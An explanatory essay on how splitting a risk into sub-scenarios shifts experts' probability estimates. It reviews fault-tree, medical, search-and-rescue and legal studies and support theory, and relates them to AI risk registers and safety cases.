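# Whether splitting a risk into sub-scenarios changes the probabilities experts assign

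## What does it mean to split a risk, and what should happen to its probability?

The unpacking effect is a change, usually a rise, in the probability that people give to a category of events when its members are named. "Death from natural causes" is a packed description because it names the category as a whole. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is an unpacked description. People tend to judge the unpacked version more likely, although both cover exactly the same deaths. Psychologists have studied the effect since the late 1970s and have found it in experts as well as students. It matters most in fields with too few past cases to count, where decisions rest on judged probabilities. The safety of advanced AI systems is one such field. Developers and researchers now list the ways a system could cause serious harm, and some try to estimate how likely each one is.

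Suppose a company will release a system only if the chance of a serious harm in the next year is below 3%. A reviewer considers the harm as a whole and puts it at 2%, so the system passes. On another day, a colleague asks the same reviewer about four routes to that harm: theft of the system, misuse by a customer, misuse by an employee, and an accident. They agree to count each incident only under its main cause, so the routes don't overlap. The reviewer gives each route 1%, which adds up to 4%, so the system fails. The verdict on the same system and the same harm depends on whether the reviewer estimates the risk as a whole or route by route.

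These figures are invented, but *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes limits of the same form. It suggests that developers state a tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

### Additivity and overlap

The reviewer has broken the rule of additivity. If routes A1 to A4 exclude one another, and together cover every way in which harm A can come about, then

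P(A) = P(A1) + P(A2) + P(A3) + P(A4).

If the four routes leave something out, the probability of the whole must exceed their sum, and 2% is even further off. Psychologists call judgments like the reviewer's subadditive, meaning that the whole is given a lower probability than the sum of its parts. The opposite pattern is called superadditivity. Additivity shows only that the two answers cannot both be right. The true chance may be 2%, 4% or some other figure.

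The probabilities in that example could simply be added because each incident was filed under one cause. Without that agreement, two routes could operate in the same year, and the sum would count that year twice. For two routes, the correct formula is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Suppose there are four independent routes at 1% each. The chance that none operates in a given year is 0.99 to the fourth power, or about 0.9606, so the chance that at least one does is 3.94%. The sum is 4%, slightly too high even though each estimate is correct. The gap grows quickly at higher probabilities. Four independent routes at 30% each sum to 120%, while the chance of at least one is 76%.

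If the routes are dependent, the gap can be much wider. One weakness in the system's safeguards might expose all four routes at once, and in the extreme case they would always occur together, making the total probability 1%. Four routes at 1% each are therefore compatible with any total from 1% to 4%. A reviewer could even defend the original 2% by allowing for overlap, but would have to believe that an average of two routes are at work whenever the harm occurs, and a colleague could ask for evidence of that.

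However much the routes overlap, "A or B" must be at least as likely as A alone, and at least as likely as B alone. A reviewer who gave theft 1% and the whole harm 0.5% would therefore be wrong. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, reported two studies which imply that people break this rule very often. Participants seemed to be averaging the likelihoods of the two events, which would place "A or B" below the likelier event. They had not misread "A or B" as "A or B, but not both".

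### Four ways to split a risk

"Splitting a risk" can mean several different operations, and they call for different arithmetic.

| Operation | The reviewer's task | What the numbers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Naming members inside one question | Give one probability for "the harm, whether through theft, misuse by a customer or employee, an accident or any other route" | Equal the probability of the packed description |
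| Asking about each member separately | Give one probability per route, for someone else to add | Sum to the whole, if the routes exclude one another and leave nothing out |
| Dividing a full list more finely | Spread 100% over "no harm", "theft" and "any other route", then over a longer list that breaks up the last entry | The new entries sum to the old one, and the other entries stay as they were |
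| Breaking one route into successive steps | Judge the chance of an attempted theft, then of success given an attempt, then of harm given success | Multiply to the probability of that route |

When a single question lists the sub-scenarios, overlap between them doesn't justify a different answer, because the reviewer is still giving one probability for the same event. This holds only if the list ends with a residual category, "or any other route". A list without it covers fewer cases than the packed description and should never get a higher probability. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a theory on the finding that people can judge the same event differently when it is described differently.

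When experts judge each outcome separately, their probabilities can be inconsistent in a way that shows only when someone adds them up. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes: death during the admission, death within a year of it, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for more than ten. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Only one of these outcomes can happen to a patient, so overlap between them cannot explain why the total exceeds 100%.

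A full list works differently because the instructions fix the total at 100%, so describing a possibility in more detail can only move probability between entries. Redelmeier and his co-authors asked 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. "None of the above" received 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but received 69% in total, leaving 19 points less for gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy. Researchers also use this format to look for partition dependence, a tendency to assign probabilities closer to equal shares for each entry on the list.

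All three of these operations divide a risk into alternatives, any one of which would be enough to cause the harm. Successive steps are different because every step has to happen for the harm to occur. If the reviewer thinks an attempted theft has a 50% chance, success given an attempt 20%, and harm given success 10%, the probability of the whole route is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1%. Each figure after the first is a conditional probability, which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Describing the same route in six steps instead of three should leave the product at 1%, because the conditional probabilities of the finer steps should be correspondingly higher.

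Practical risk models mix alternatives with chains. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) drew scenarios as a tree that starts from an initiating event, such as an equipment failure. Each path through the tree is a chain, so its probabilities are multiplied. Paths that end in the same damage are alternatives, so their probabilities are added. An analyst who redraws the tree may change both the chains and the alternatives at once, and cannot tell from a shift in the final figure which change produced it.

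### Comparing groups and comparing one person's answers

Both medical experiments used a between-person comparison. The researchers divided the physicians at random, gave each group one version of the question, and compared the group averages. The imaginary reviewer, who answered both versions, illustrates a within-person comparison.

A between-person comparison isolates the effect of the description better. Each participant sees only one version, so they can't adjust a second answer to match the first, and an earlier question can't suggest ideas that influence a later answer. With random assignment, the groups differ in knowledge and caution only by chance. The design is also closer to ordinary practice, where a reviewer normally works from one list and never learns what they would have answered with another.

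The drawback is that no individual physician has contradicted himself or herself. A physician who gave 69% to survival beyond ten years may well have been too optimistic, but made no error of addition. Only the group's averages can show an inconsistency. If every physician held four probabilities that added up to 100%, the four means would also add up to 100%, however much the physicians disagreed. Means from small random groups will miss that total by some margin, but Redelmeier and his co-authors put the 95% confidence interval for their sum at 134% to 194%, well above 100%.

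The median probabilities from a group of experts may not total 100%, even when each expert's own probabilities do. If three experts are each certain of a different one of three outcomes, the median for every outcome is 0%. Reports of expert surveys often give medians, and medians that don't add up are poor evidence that any expert's judgment was inconsistent.

Comparing each person's estimates for the whole risk and its parts reveals contradictions directly and can show how many people make them. But this comparison may understate the effect of splitting, because someone who has just said 2% for the whole can lower the estimates for the parts to match. A list of routes may also remind people of a real possibility they had overlooked, in which case raising the estimate can be reasonable.

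### Safety cases, risk registers and the choice of scenarios

The question matters in practice because safety documents have to choose how to describe risks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and that the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks. The paper's example starts from the claim that an AI system will not lead to catastrophic impact, then supports it by addressing two hazardous events: the system helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the system only appears to share its developers' aims.

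A risk register is a list of identified risks with an estimated likelihood and severity for each. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides a template, written for the US standards agency NIST, in which each row describes one scenario. For instance, builders might cut an unprotected fibre-optic cable and leave a company without its financial systems. The row records the scenario's probability, its impact and the person responsible for it, and managers higher up later combine the registers of different departments. In the terms used above, whoever fills in a register judges each member separately. The format allows rows to overlap, so anyone who adds up the likelihoods has to check for that first.

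*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. Kaplan and Garrick noted that these scenarios are really categories. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of every size and kind, each with slightly different damage. An analyst could keep dividing it without end, and so has to choose which list of scenarios to use. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the categories to exclude one another, and their method needs this because it finds the chance of damage above a given level by adding the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that severe.

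Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection to the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear power plants. Critics argued that the real list of scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis is incomplete, and the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the analysis is incomplete. They proposed an extra category called "other" and asked what probability it should have, noting that analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet. The extra category makes the list logically complete, but much then depends on one judged probability for a category that nobody can describe. The Stanford doctors gave the possibilities under "none of the above" a lower total probability when the list named none of them than when it named some.

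Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, found no consensus on what it means for a set of scenarios to be comprehensive. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on known failure modes, whereas the capabilities of modern AI systems emerge unpredictably. Feakins and colleagues think it is still unclear which hazardous events an AI developer should identify. Existing catalogues of AI risks can help, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats a warning that they may give a misleading sense of completeness. The rating criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless include publishing the identified scenarios, with severity and probability scores.

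Two teams can therefore work carefully on the same system and produce different lists. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, recognised that different methods of building scenarios give different sets for the same problem. They found this awkward for the definition of risk, so they treated any particular list as an approximation to a "true" set, but they did not consider it a problem in practice. That is right as long as the probability people give to a group of outcomes stays the same however finely the list divides it, but among the Stanford doctors that probability changed by 19 percentage points.

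## How far do experts' probabilities move when a category is spelled out?

Spelling out a category shifted the Stanford doctors' estimates by 19 points. In other experiments, it shifted professionals' average estimates by anywhere from 3 to 75 points. The form of the question, especially whether the answers had to add up to 100%, explains more of that range than profession does.

### Causes left off a fault tree

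In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to judge the causes of a car failing to start, using a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six named branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief, plus a seventh for "all other problems". The named branches listed more specific causes, such as lights left on, cold weather and a broken fan belt under the battery.

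Some college students saw this full tree, and others saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures each branch on their tree caused, and the numbers had to add up to 100. The researchers warned in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. A student who noticed the gaps should therefore have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems".

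*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the average answers, along with those of professional mechanics who did the same task.

| Branch | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, pruned tree (29) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | 41% | 48% |
| Starting system | 20% | removed | 11% | removed |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | 10% | 23% |
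| Ignition system | 14% | removed | 25% | removed |
| Other engine problems | 8% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Mischief | 5% | removed | 2% | removed |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 6% | 22% |
| What "all other problems" should have received | | 47% | | 44% |

Students with the full tree gave 39% to the three branches that the pruned tree lacked. Without those branches, only about 6 of the 39 points went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the causes still listed. The students' answers to the pruned tree are almost exactly what they would be if the missing causes did not exist and the full tree's other branches were scaled up to total 100%. That calculation gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for other engine problems and 13% for everything else.

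A second pruned tree kept the starting system, ignition and mischief branches but dropped battery, fuel and engine. Students gave "all other problems" 23%, when it should have received 61%. Simply scaling up the remaining branches to total 100% would have given it 17%, so these students made some allowance for what was missing. Perhaps the lack of a battery or fuel branch is easier to notice.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. Their results were slightly better than that description implies. About 16 of the 38 missing points, or roughly 40%, went to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. Still, the mechanics gave the category only half the probability it should have had, and with groups of 13 and 16, a few unusual answers could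 shift the averages a good deal.

Because the answers had to total 100, this task measured only how people divided up the failures, not how often they expected the car to fail. A follow-up study replicated the original result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure from any cause was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This second finding is more worrying for anyone estimating a risk, because omitting branches lowered the estimate of the total.

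Fischhoff and colleagues also tried two other changes. Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, changed people's judgments only a little, but when one branch was presented as two, people gave it more importance. In this experiment, asking for a separate number mattered more than naming extra examples. Someone who reads a longer list of battery faults still writes down one number for the battery, whereas someone who sees the branch in two pieces writes down two numbers, which are easy to set too high.

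### Why "all other problems" gets too little

The pruned-tree result has several possible explanations, some of which would make the participants look quite reasonable. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three of them in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

One explanation is availability. People judge a category by the causes they can bring to mind, so they may overlook ignition faults if the tree has no ignition branch. Another is ambiguity, which arises when a cause could belong under more than one heading. A flat battery stops the starter motor from turning, so a person whose tree has no battery branch might remember flat batteries but count them under the starting system. The last is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and would have included anything important, and so take a missing branch as a sign that its causes are rare.

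To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also had people generate causes, which isolated availability, and sort causes into categories, which revealed ambiguity. They concluded that biased availability broadly threatened the validity of such estimates, and that ambiguity added to the problem wherever the designer of a tree could not remove it. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like, but credibility caused none of the underestimation.

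The most charitable explanation, that people were deferring to the expert who drew the tree, therefore failed. If it were right, an analyst could fix the problem by telling readers not to defer. But the original instructions had already said that the branches were probably incomplete, and that warning did not make anyone think of ignition faults. Ambiguity is a partial explanation, because some of the points that seem to have gone to the wrong branch may reflect a different way of classifying the same causes.

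### Doctors with a fixed total, and without one

In a study by Redelmeier and colleagues, Stanford doctors estimated the probabilities of a patient's possible diagnoses from either a short list or a longer one that named more diseases. Gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy appeared on both lists. The average probability for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one, while the figures imply a fall of only about 4 points for ectopic pregnancy. The patient and her symptoms were the same in both cases, so the estimates fell because the longer list named more diseases.

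A longer list may have reminded the doctors of a disease they had overlooked, such as a kidney infection. That is unlikely to explain the heart attack question, in which the four prognoses totalled 164%, because any physician knows that a patient who survives the first year may live for another five or fifteen. Redelmeier and his co-authors attribute the excess to attention, because the question drew attention to one part of the patient's timeline and not to the rest. The excess total alone does not show that all four estimates were too high, but every group also gave a probability above the frequency in the medical literature, which suggests that they were.

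The researchers also tested whether people overestimate whatever outcome a question asks about, even when only two outcomes are possible. They gave the heart attack case to 149 fourth-year medical students at the University of Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and their average was 78%. The other half judged the chance that he would die during it, and their average was 21%. The total was 99%, with a 95% confidence interval of 94% to 104%, so asking about an outcome was not enough to inflate its estimate. The excess appeared when the question named one outcome and grouped several others together as everything else. This comparison assumes that medical students and experienced physicians make this kind of judgment in the same way.

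The two-outcome result also helps answer another objection, that a question can work as a hint. A physician who is asked about survival beyond ten years may infer that the researcher considers it a serious possibility. But hints of that kind should have raised the estimates for both survival and death in hospital, and the two did not both rise. The physicians in the four-outcome study also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes for the same patient. Redelmeier and his co-authors accept that hints may contribute to the effect, but they do not accept that hints explain all of it.

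Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, gave a similar task to Dutch general practitioners. They posted questionnaires to 300 randomly selected doctors, and 86 completed them. The women averaged 15 years in practice and the men 19. In three of the cases, the doctors saw either a short list (two diagnoses and "other") or a long one (five diagnoses and "other"). The doctors were told that the patient had only one of the illnesses. The important change was that they were not told their answers must add up to 100%, and they marked each possibility on its own scale. The first patient was the young woman from the Stanford study.

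In the table, "other" on the short list covers the same possibilities as four entries on the long list, so the researchers added those four together. The last two columns show the average for "other" divided by the total of all the averages, which is the share "other" would have had if the answers summed to 100%.

| Case | "Other", short list | Same possibilities, long list | Total of all answers, short and long | Rescaled, short list | Rescaled, long list |
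|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 123% | 122% and 182% | 54% | 68% |
| 2 | 33% | 84% | 121% and 168% | 27% | 50% |
| 3 | 37% | 112% | 121% and 198% | 31% | 57% |

These changes are very large. In the first and third cases, the probabilities should have totaled at most 100% but came to more, even without counting the two diagnoses that appeared on both lists. Even the short lists totaled about 121%.

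For the same patient, the Dutch doctors' probabilities rose by 57 points and the Stanford doctors' by 19. Most of that difference disappears when the Dutch probabilities are rescaled to total 100%. The Dutch figures then become 54% and 68%, close to Stanford's 50% and 69%. Witteman and colleagues suggest that the Stanford doctors had a stronger instruction to keep the total at 100%.

In the first case, the Dutch doctors gave the two diagnoses on both lists 25% and 31% on the short list, then 30% and 29% on the long one. They added appendicitis and the other new diagnoses without lowering the combined probability of the old ones, so the total rose from 122% to 182%. Dividing by these totals reduces the old diagnoses' share from 46% to 32%. The Stanford doctors, whose probabilities had to total 100%, had to make that reduction themselves, and they took most of it from gastroenteritis. A fixed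 total therefore hides part of the increase and makes the rest appear as lower probabilities for the other entries. The match does not prove that both groups reasoned alike, since doctors who must reach 100% may weigh the diagnoses against each other more carefully.

The study also tested whether the increases merely reflected doctors' careless use of words. Some doctors marked their answers on a scale labelled with phrases, some on a scale of numbers and some on a scale with both. With numbers alone, the probabilities still rose from 63% to 117%, from 28% to 74% and from 30% to 88%. The type of scale made a statistically significant difference only in the third case, where the increase was greatest with words.

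### A lost hunter and five ways out

Each doctor in both studies saw only one version of each question, so the comparisons are between groups. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, questioned the same people before and after they had considered the parts. He interviewed 32 men at a search and rescue conference, all formally trained in planning searches for missing people. They had helped to plan about 26 searches on average, and individual totals ranged from 1 to 200.

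Search planners routinely draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments, and estimate the probability that the missing person is in each one. They also estimate the probability that the person is outside the area, a residual category they call the "rest of the world". According to Hill, searches most often fail to find someone in a reasonable time because the person has left the search area and the planners have been too slow to expand it.

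Hill's imaginary case involved a 27-year-old deer hunter lost in the woods of Nova Scotia. Water surrounded most of the 29-square-kilometre search area, which left only a few ways out. Each planner first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside and outside the area. Half then judged five segments inside the area, while the other half judged five routes by which he could have left. Finally, everyone estimated the inside and outside chances again.

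The planners who considered the exit routes first gave the "rest of the world" 19%. They then gave the five routes a total of 72%, but raised their overall estimate to only 22%. The pattern was similar but less dramatic among the planners who considered the segments. They started at about 81% for the search area, gave its segments a total of 107%, and finished at 85%.

Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total probability than they had just given the whole. Hill also cites a study of chest pain by Cahan and colleagues, in which 65% of physicians did the same. Only 11 planners raised their estimate of the whole after going through the parts. The average change was small, but the two groups moved in opposite directions, and the difference between them was statistically significant.

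The 72% may overstate the problem. Hill's script listed five ways the hunter could have wandered out of the area, and planners then had to give the probability that he had left by each one. A planner could have taken this to mean "supposing he did leave, how likely is this route?" Answers to that question should add up to 100%, even if there is only a 19% chance that he left at all. If some planners understood it that way and others didn't, the average would fall between 19% and 100%, with a wide spread. The spread was wide, with a standard deviation of 58 points. This reading would also explain why the planners hardly changed their overall estimate. It is harder to apply to the segments, whose total exceeded 100%.

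Taken at face value, these numbers could change a search. If planners divide only the search area, as they normally do, and a computer scales their answers to add up to 100%, the averages from Hill's first group (107% for the segments and 16% for the outside) become 87% and 13%. If they divide only the outside, the other group's averages (78% for the search area and 72% for the exits) become 52% and 48%. A team then searches the whole area, with a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and finds nobody. Bayes' theorem, which planners use to update the map after each search, raises the chance that he is outside to 23% in the first case and 65% in the second. In the first case the team would probably search the same woods again, and in the second it would start looking further away.

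### Does knowing more make an expert steadier?

The mechanics did better than the students, which suggests that knowing a subject somewhat reduces the effect of leaving branches out. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports the same pattern in another experiment with pruned fault trees. People who knew more about the subject still did not fully allow for the missing branches, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less. This fits with Russo and Kolzow's emphasis on availability, because someone who repairs ignition systems for a living is more likely to think of them when the diagram leaves them out.

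Hill found no evidence that more experienced search planners were less affected. He compared the 16 who had planned at least 15 searches with the 16 who had planned 10 or fewer. Eight of the more experienced planners raised their overall estimate after considering its parts, compared with three of the less experienced ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. In both groups, the parts added up to around 40 points more than the original estimate on average.

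These results are compatible. Expertise may help more with an incomplete list than with a complete one. Mechanics know causes that a pruned tree leaves out and can add them. The planners saw all five exits, so they had nothing to recall, and knowing more about lost hunters does not stop a person from giving each exit a probability that is slightly too high.

Experts also differ in how seriously they take alternative scenarios. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001, online 2017) asked professional observers of world politics about close-call counterfactuals, which are claims that history nearly turned out differently. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject such claims about outcomes that their theory already explained. A list of the ways a crisis could have ended in war might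 therefore affect these experts' estimates less. That would make their estimates more stable, but not necessarily more accurate, because the theory could be wrong.

### When the estimate leads to a decision

Experts' probabilities affect patients and clients through the actions people base on them, and two groups of researchers studied those actions directly. Redelmeier and his co-authors gave 148 fourth-year medical students the case of a 43-year-old journalist with fever and headache. Her sinuses were tender, which suggested an ordinary infection, but she also had lupus, a disease of the immune system, and took steroids for it. Half of the students read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a version that also mentioned inflammation of the blood vessels in the brain, lupus affecting the brain, an infection inside the skull, and bleeding around the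 brain.

A head scan is not normally necessary for sinusitis. Of the students who read the short sentence, 20% recommended one, compared with 32% of those who read the long sentence, although the facts about the patient were identical. The objection about hints is stronger here than in the heart attack study, because a student may reasonably think that nobody mentions bleeding around the brain without a reason. The two-outcome check does not address that. The experiment also does not show which group was right about the scan. It does show that a few extra diagnoses in one sentence can change a recommendation, even when nobody asks for a probability.

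*Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies of experienced attorneys, using personal injury, child custody and antitrust cases. The first three tested whether the probabilities they gave would add up to 100% when there were two complementary outcomes and to more than 100% when there were more. The next two tested whether listing an outcome's components would make it seem more likely. Like the doctors, the attorneys gave higher probabilities to outcomes that were described in more detail.

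In the sixth study, the attorneys advised on a settlement offer. More detail about the ways a client could win made rejecting the offer more attractive, and more detail about the ways the client could lose made accepting it more attractive. A small change in probability can have this effect. For example, if winning at trial would bring $1 million and the offer is $400,000, a lawyer who sees a 35% chance of winning should recommend the offer and one who sees a 45% chance should recommend rejecting it, leaving aside legal costs and any dislike of risk. A lawyer who prepares by listing every route to victory could raise their estimate above 40% without learning anything new about the case.

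### Comparing the professions

The studies that report probabilities for both a broad category and its parts can go side by side.

| Professionals | Category | Judged as a whole | Sum of its parts | Did answers have to total 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 car mechanics | Causes missing from the pruned tree, with "all other problems" | 22% | 44% | Yes |
| 59 hospital doctors | Diagnoses other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy | 50% | 69% | Yes |
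| 86 general practitioners | "Other" diagnoses in three cases | 66%, 33%, 37% | 123%, 84%, 112% | No |
| 16 search planners | Lost hunter outside the search area | 19% | 72% | No |

When the answers had to add up to a fixed total, the gap was 22 points for mechanics and 19 for hospital doctors. Without a fixed total, it was between 51 and 75 points for general practitioners and 53 for search planners. After rescaling, the general practitioners' gaps shrink to between 14 and 26 points, in the same range as those of the mechanics and hospital doctors. There is no sign in these figures that one profession is much more prone to the effect than another. But the groups are small and judged different things, so a real difference of several points could easily go unnoticed.

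The heart attack question also had no fixed total. It does not fit in the table because nobody judged a broad category for comparison, but its total of 164% is similar to the 168% to 198% that the Dutch doctors gave to their long lists.

The change can also be measured as a ratio. The mechanics' figure doubled, while the hospital doctors' rose by less than 40% from a higher starting level. In the Dutch study, "other" nearly doubled in the first case and tripled in the third. A ratio is more useful when the risk is small. Adding 20 points makes little sense for a harm that someone puts at 2%, whereas doubling would take it to 4%. None of these experiments involved categories that rare, so they don't show whether the same ratios would hold.

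All the large gaps come from studies in which people gave a separate number for each part. There is less evidence that spelling out the parts changes a single estimate of the whole. The planners' overall figure for the "rest of the world" rose by 3 points after they had worked through five ways of reaching that outcome, and extra detail on the fault tree had only small effects. However, the pruned tree lowered people's estimates of starting failures from all causes, and Fox and Birke found that lawyers gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail. A professional who reads a list of scenarios and then gives one number may therefore change their estimate a little or a lot, but if they give a number for every scenario, the total will usually be well above their original estimate.

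## Why does a more detailed description usually seem more likely?

Psychologists have two main explanations for results like the probabilities physicians gave to four outcomes of a heart attack, which added up to 164%. One is that the wording of a description affects how much evidence comes to mind. The other is that people's beliefs are consistent, but they make random errors when they turn those beliefs into numbers, and the errors build up when someone adds several numbers.

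### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's support theory attaches probability to descriptions instead of events. A description's support, written s, is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, explain that support can come from data, such as a local murder rate, or from an impression, such as how much Jim resembles a typical engineering student. If exactly one of two descriptions, A and B, must be true, the judged probability of A is

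P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Rottenstreich and Tversky used a trial verdict as an example when they extended the theory in 1997. Suppose a jury will convict, acquit or fail to agree (a hung jury). The figures below are invented.

| Description | Its support | Support for the alternative | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guilty verdict | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| An acquittal or a hung jury | 3 | 8 | 27% |
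| An acquittal | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| A hung jury | 2 | 9 | 18% |

The first two rows describe the same event, but naming the two ways to avoid a guilty verdict raises its support from 2 to 3. In the third row, the alternative to an acquittal is "any other outcome", which covers a guilty verdict (support 8) and a hung jury (support 2). Described together in this way, they have a support of 9 instead of 10. The fourth row works the same way, so the two separate judgments add up to 36%.

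The theory states this pattern as two inequalities. If A1 and A2 do not overlap and together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

In the trial, these supports are 2, 3 and 4. Implicit subadditivity is the left inequality, between the packed and unpacked descriptions. Explicit subadditivity is the right inequality, between the unpacked description and its parts judged one at a time. Tversky and Koehler originally assumed that a description listing its parts has as much support as those parts combined. Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed that assumption and suggested two reasons why the list might have less support. People may merge the listed parts back into one category, or they may start from their estimate for one part and add too little for the others.

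The left-hand inequality usually holds, but it has exceptions. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) cites an experiment in which participants judged "pneumonia or another disease" a less likely cause of death than "disease".

With only two possibilities, the formula guarantees a total of 100%. A guilty verdict gets 8/(8 + 2), or 80%, and "no guilty verdict" gets the other 20%. But someone who judges the three outcomes one at a time gives 80% to a guilty verdict, 18% to an acquittal and 18% to a hung jury, which makes 116%. Each outcome gets a higher probability when it is the one being judged, because the other two are then grouped together. Some other theories of belief that drop additivity, such as Shafer's theory of belief functions, imply that the total should be 100% or less. The experiments contradict these theories as accounts of how people think,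 though Koehler and colleagues point out that they are theories of how evidence ought to work.

### Evidence that fits every possibility

If one suspect in a murder becomes more likely to be guilty, the others must become less likely. But a new clue can increase the support for every suspect's guilt at once. Koehler and colleagues predicted that the judged probabilities would then all rise together, which they called the enhancement effect.

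To test this, they asked 115 Stanford students and staff about imaginary college students, each of whom majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Given one course that a student had taken, participants judged the probability of each major separately. Another 46 students rated how closely each course related to each major, from 0 to 10, which provided an independent measure of support.

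| Course taken | Average relatedness to the four majors | Total probability of the four majors | Total from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 218% | 245% |
| Western civilization | 6.5 | 196% | 213% |
| French literature | 2.8 | 161% | 130% |
| Modern physics | 2.0 | 142% | 120% |

Only seven of the 115 participants had totals of 100% or less. The totals were also higher for the courses that suited social scientists. A statistics course fits all four majors, but it cannot make all four more likely at once, because each student has only one major.

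The basic formula does not explain the difference between courses, because all the probabilities stay the same if support doubles for every major and for the packed alternatives. Koehler and colleagues therefore proposed that people neglect the alternatives more when the option being judged has strong support. They set the support for the packed alternatives at w times the sum of their separate supports, where w = 1 − b × s(A), s(A) is the support for the option being judged, and b is a positive number estimated from the data.

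For example, suppose four options have equal support and b is 0.1. If each has a support of 2, w is 0.8, and each option gets a probability of 2/(2 + 0.8 × 6), or 29%. The total is 118%. If each has a support of 6, w falls to 0.4, each option gets 45%, and the total rises to 182%.

Koehler and colleagues found that b = 0.107 fitted their results best. With that value, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average answers, but they exaggerated the difference between courses. The last column of the table shows these predictions, calculated from the relatedness ratings. For economics after a statistics course, the formula gives 87%, while participants averaged 66%. The direction of the effect is much better established than its exact mathematical form.

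Participants might have confused the probability that a statistics student majors in economics with the probability that an economics major takes statistics. The second probability can be high for all four majors without contradiction. In another experiment, Koehler and colleagues asked 35 students for the second probability. Their answers were always higher than the first group's for courses typical of social scientists, and always lower for the other courses. People could evidently tell the two questions apart, although some confusion may have added to the effect.

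The effect also appeared when the researchers gave people more evidence instead of different evidence. When participants knew only that Greg had taken a course on logic, the judged probabilities of his four possible majors totalled 148%. After they learned about his jobs, other courses and interests, the total rose to 168% or 188%, depending on which details they saw. In a murder story adapted from a P. D. James novel, the total for four suspects rose from 143% to 181% as participants received more clues. Only the artist, who gained an alibi, was judged less likely to be guilty.

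Across these studies, enhancement raised the total by about 20% on average. The size of the excess depends on how well the evidence suits the items on the list, so taking a fixed percentage off the sum of separate estimates cannot correct it.

### Memory, attention and limited capacity

Support theory does not explain why a packed description has less support. Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, criticize it for relying on vague rules of thumb, such as availability, without specifying the underlying memory processes. Researchers have proposed at least three processes, which could all operate at once.

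Naming the members of a category may remind people of ones they had forgotten. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* found that when people count events in their own lives, their counts for specific kinds of event can add up to more than their count for a broader category, even when those kinds cover only part of it. This subadditivity therefore doesn't require people to guess about unfamiliar things. The specific questions may bring back memories that the broader one misses, but people may also overcount each kind.

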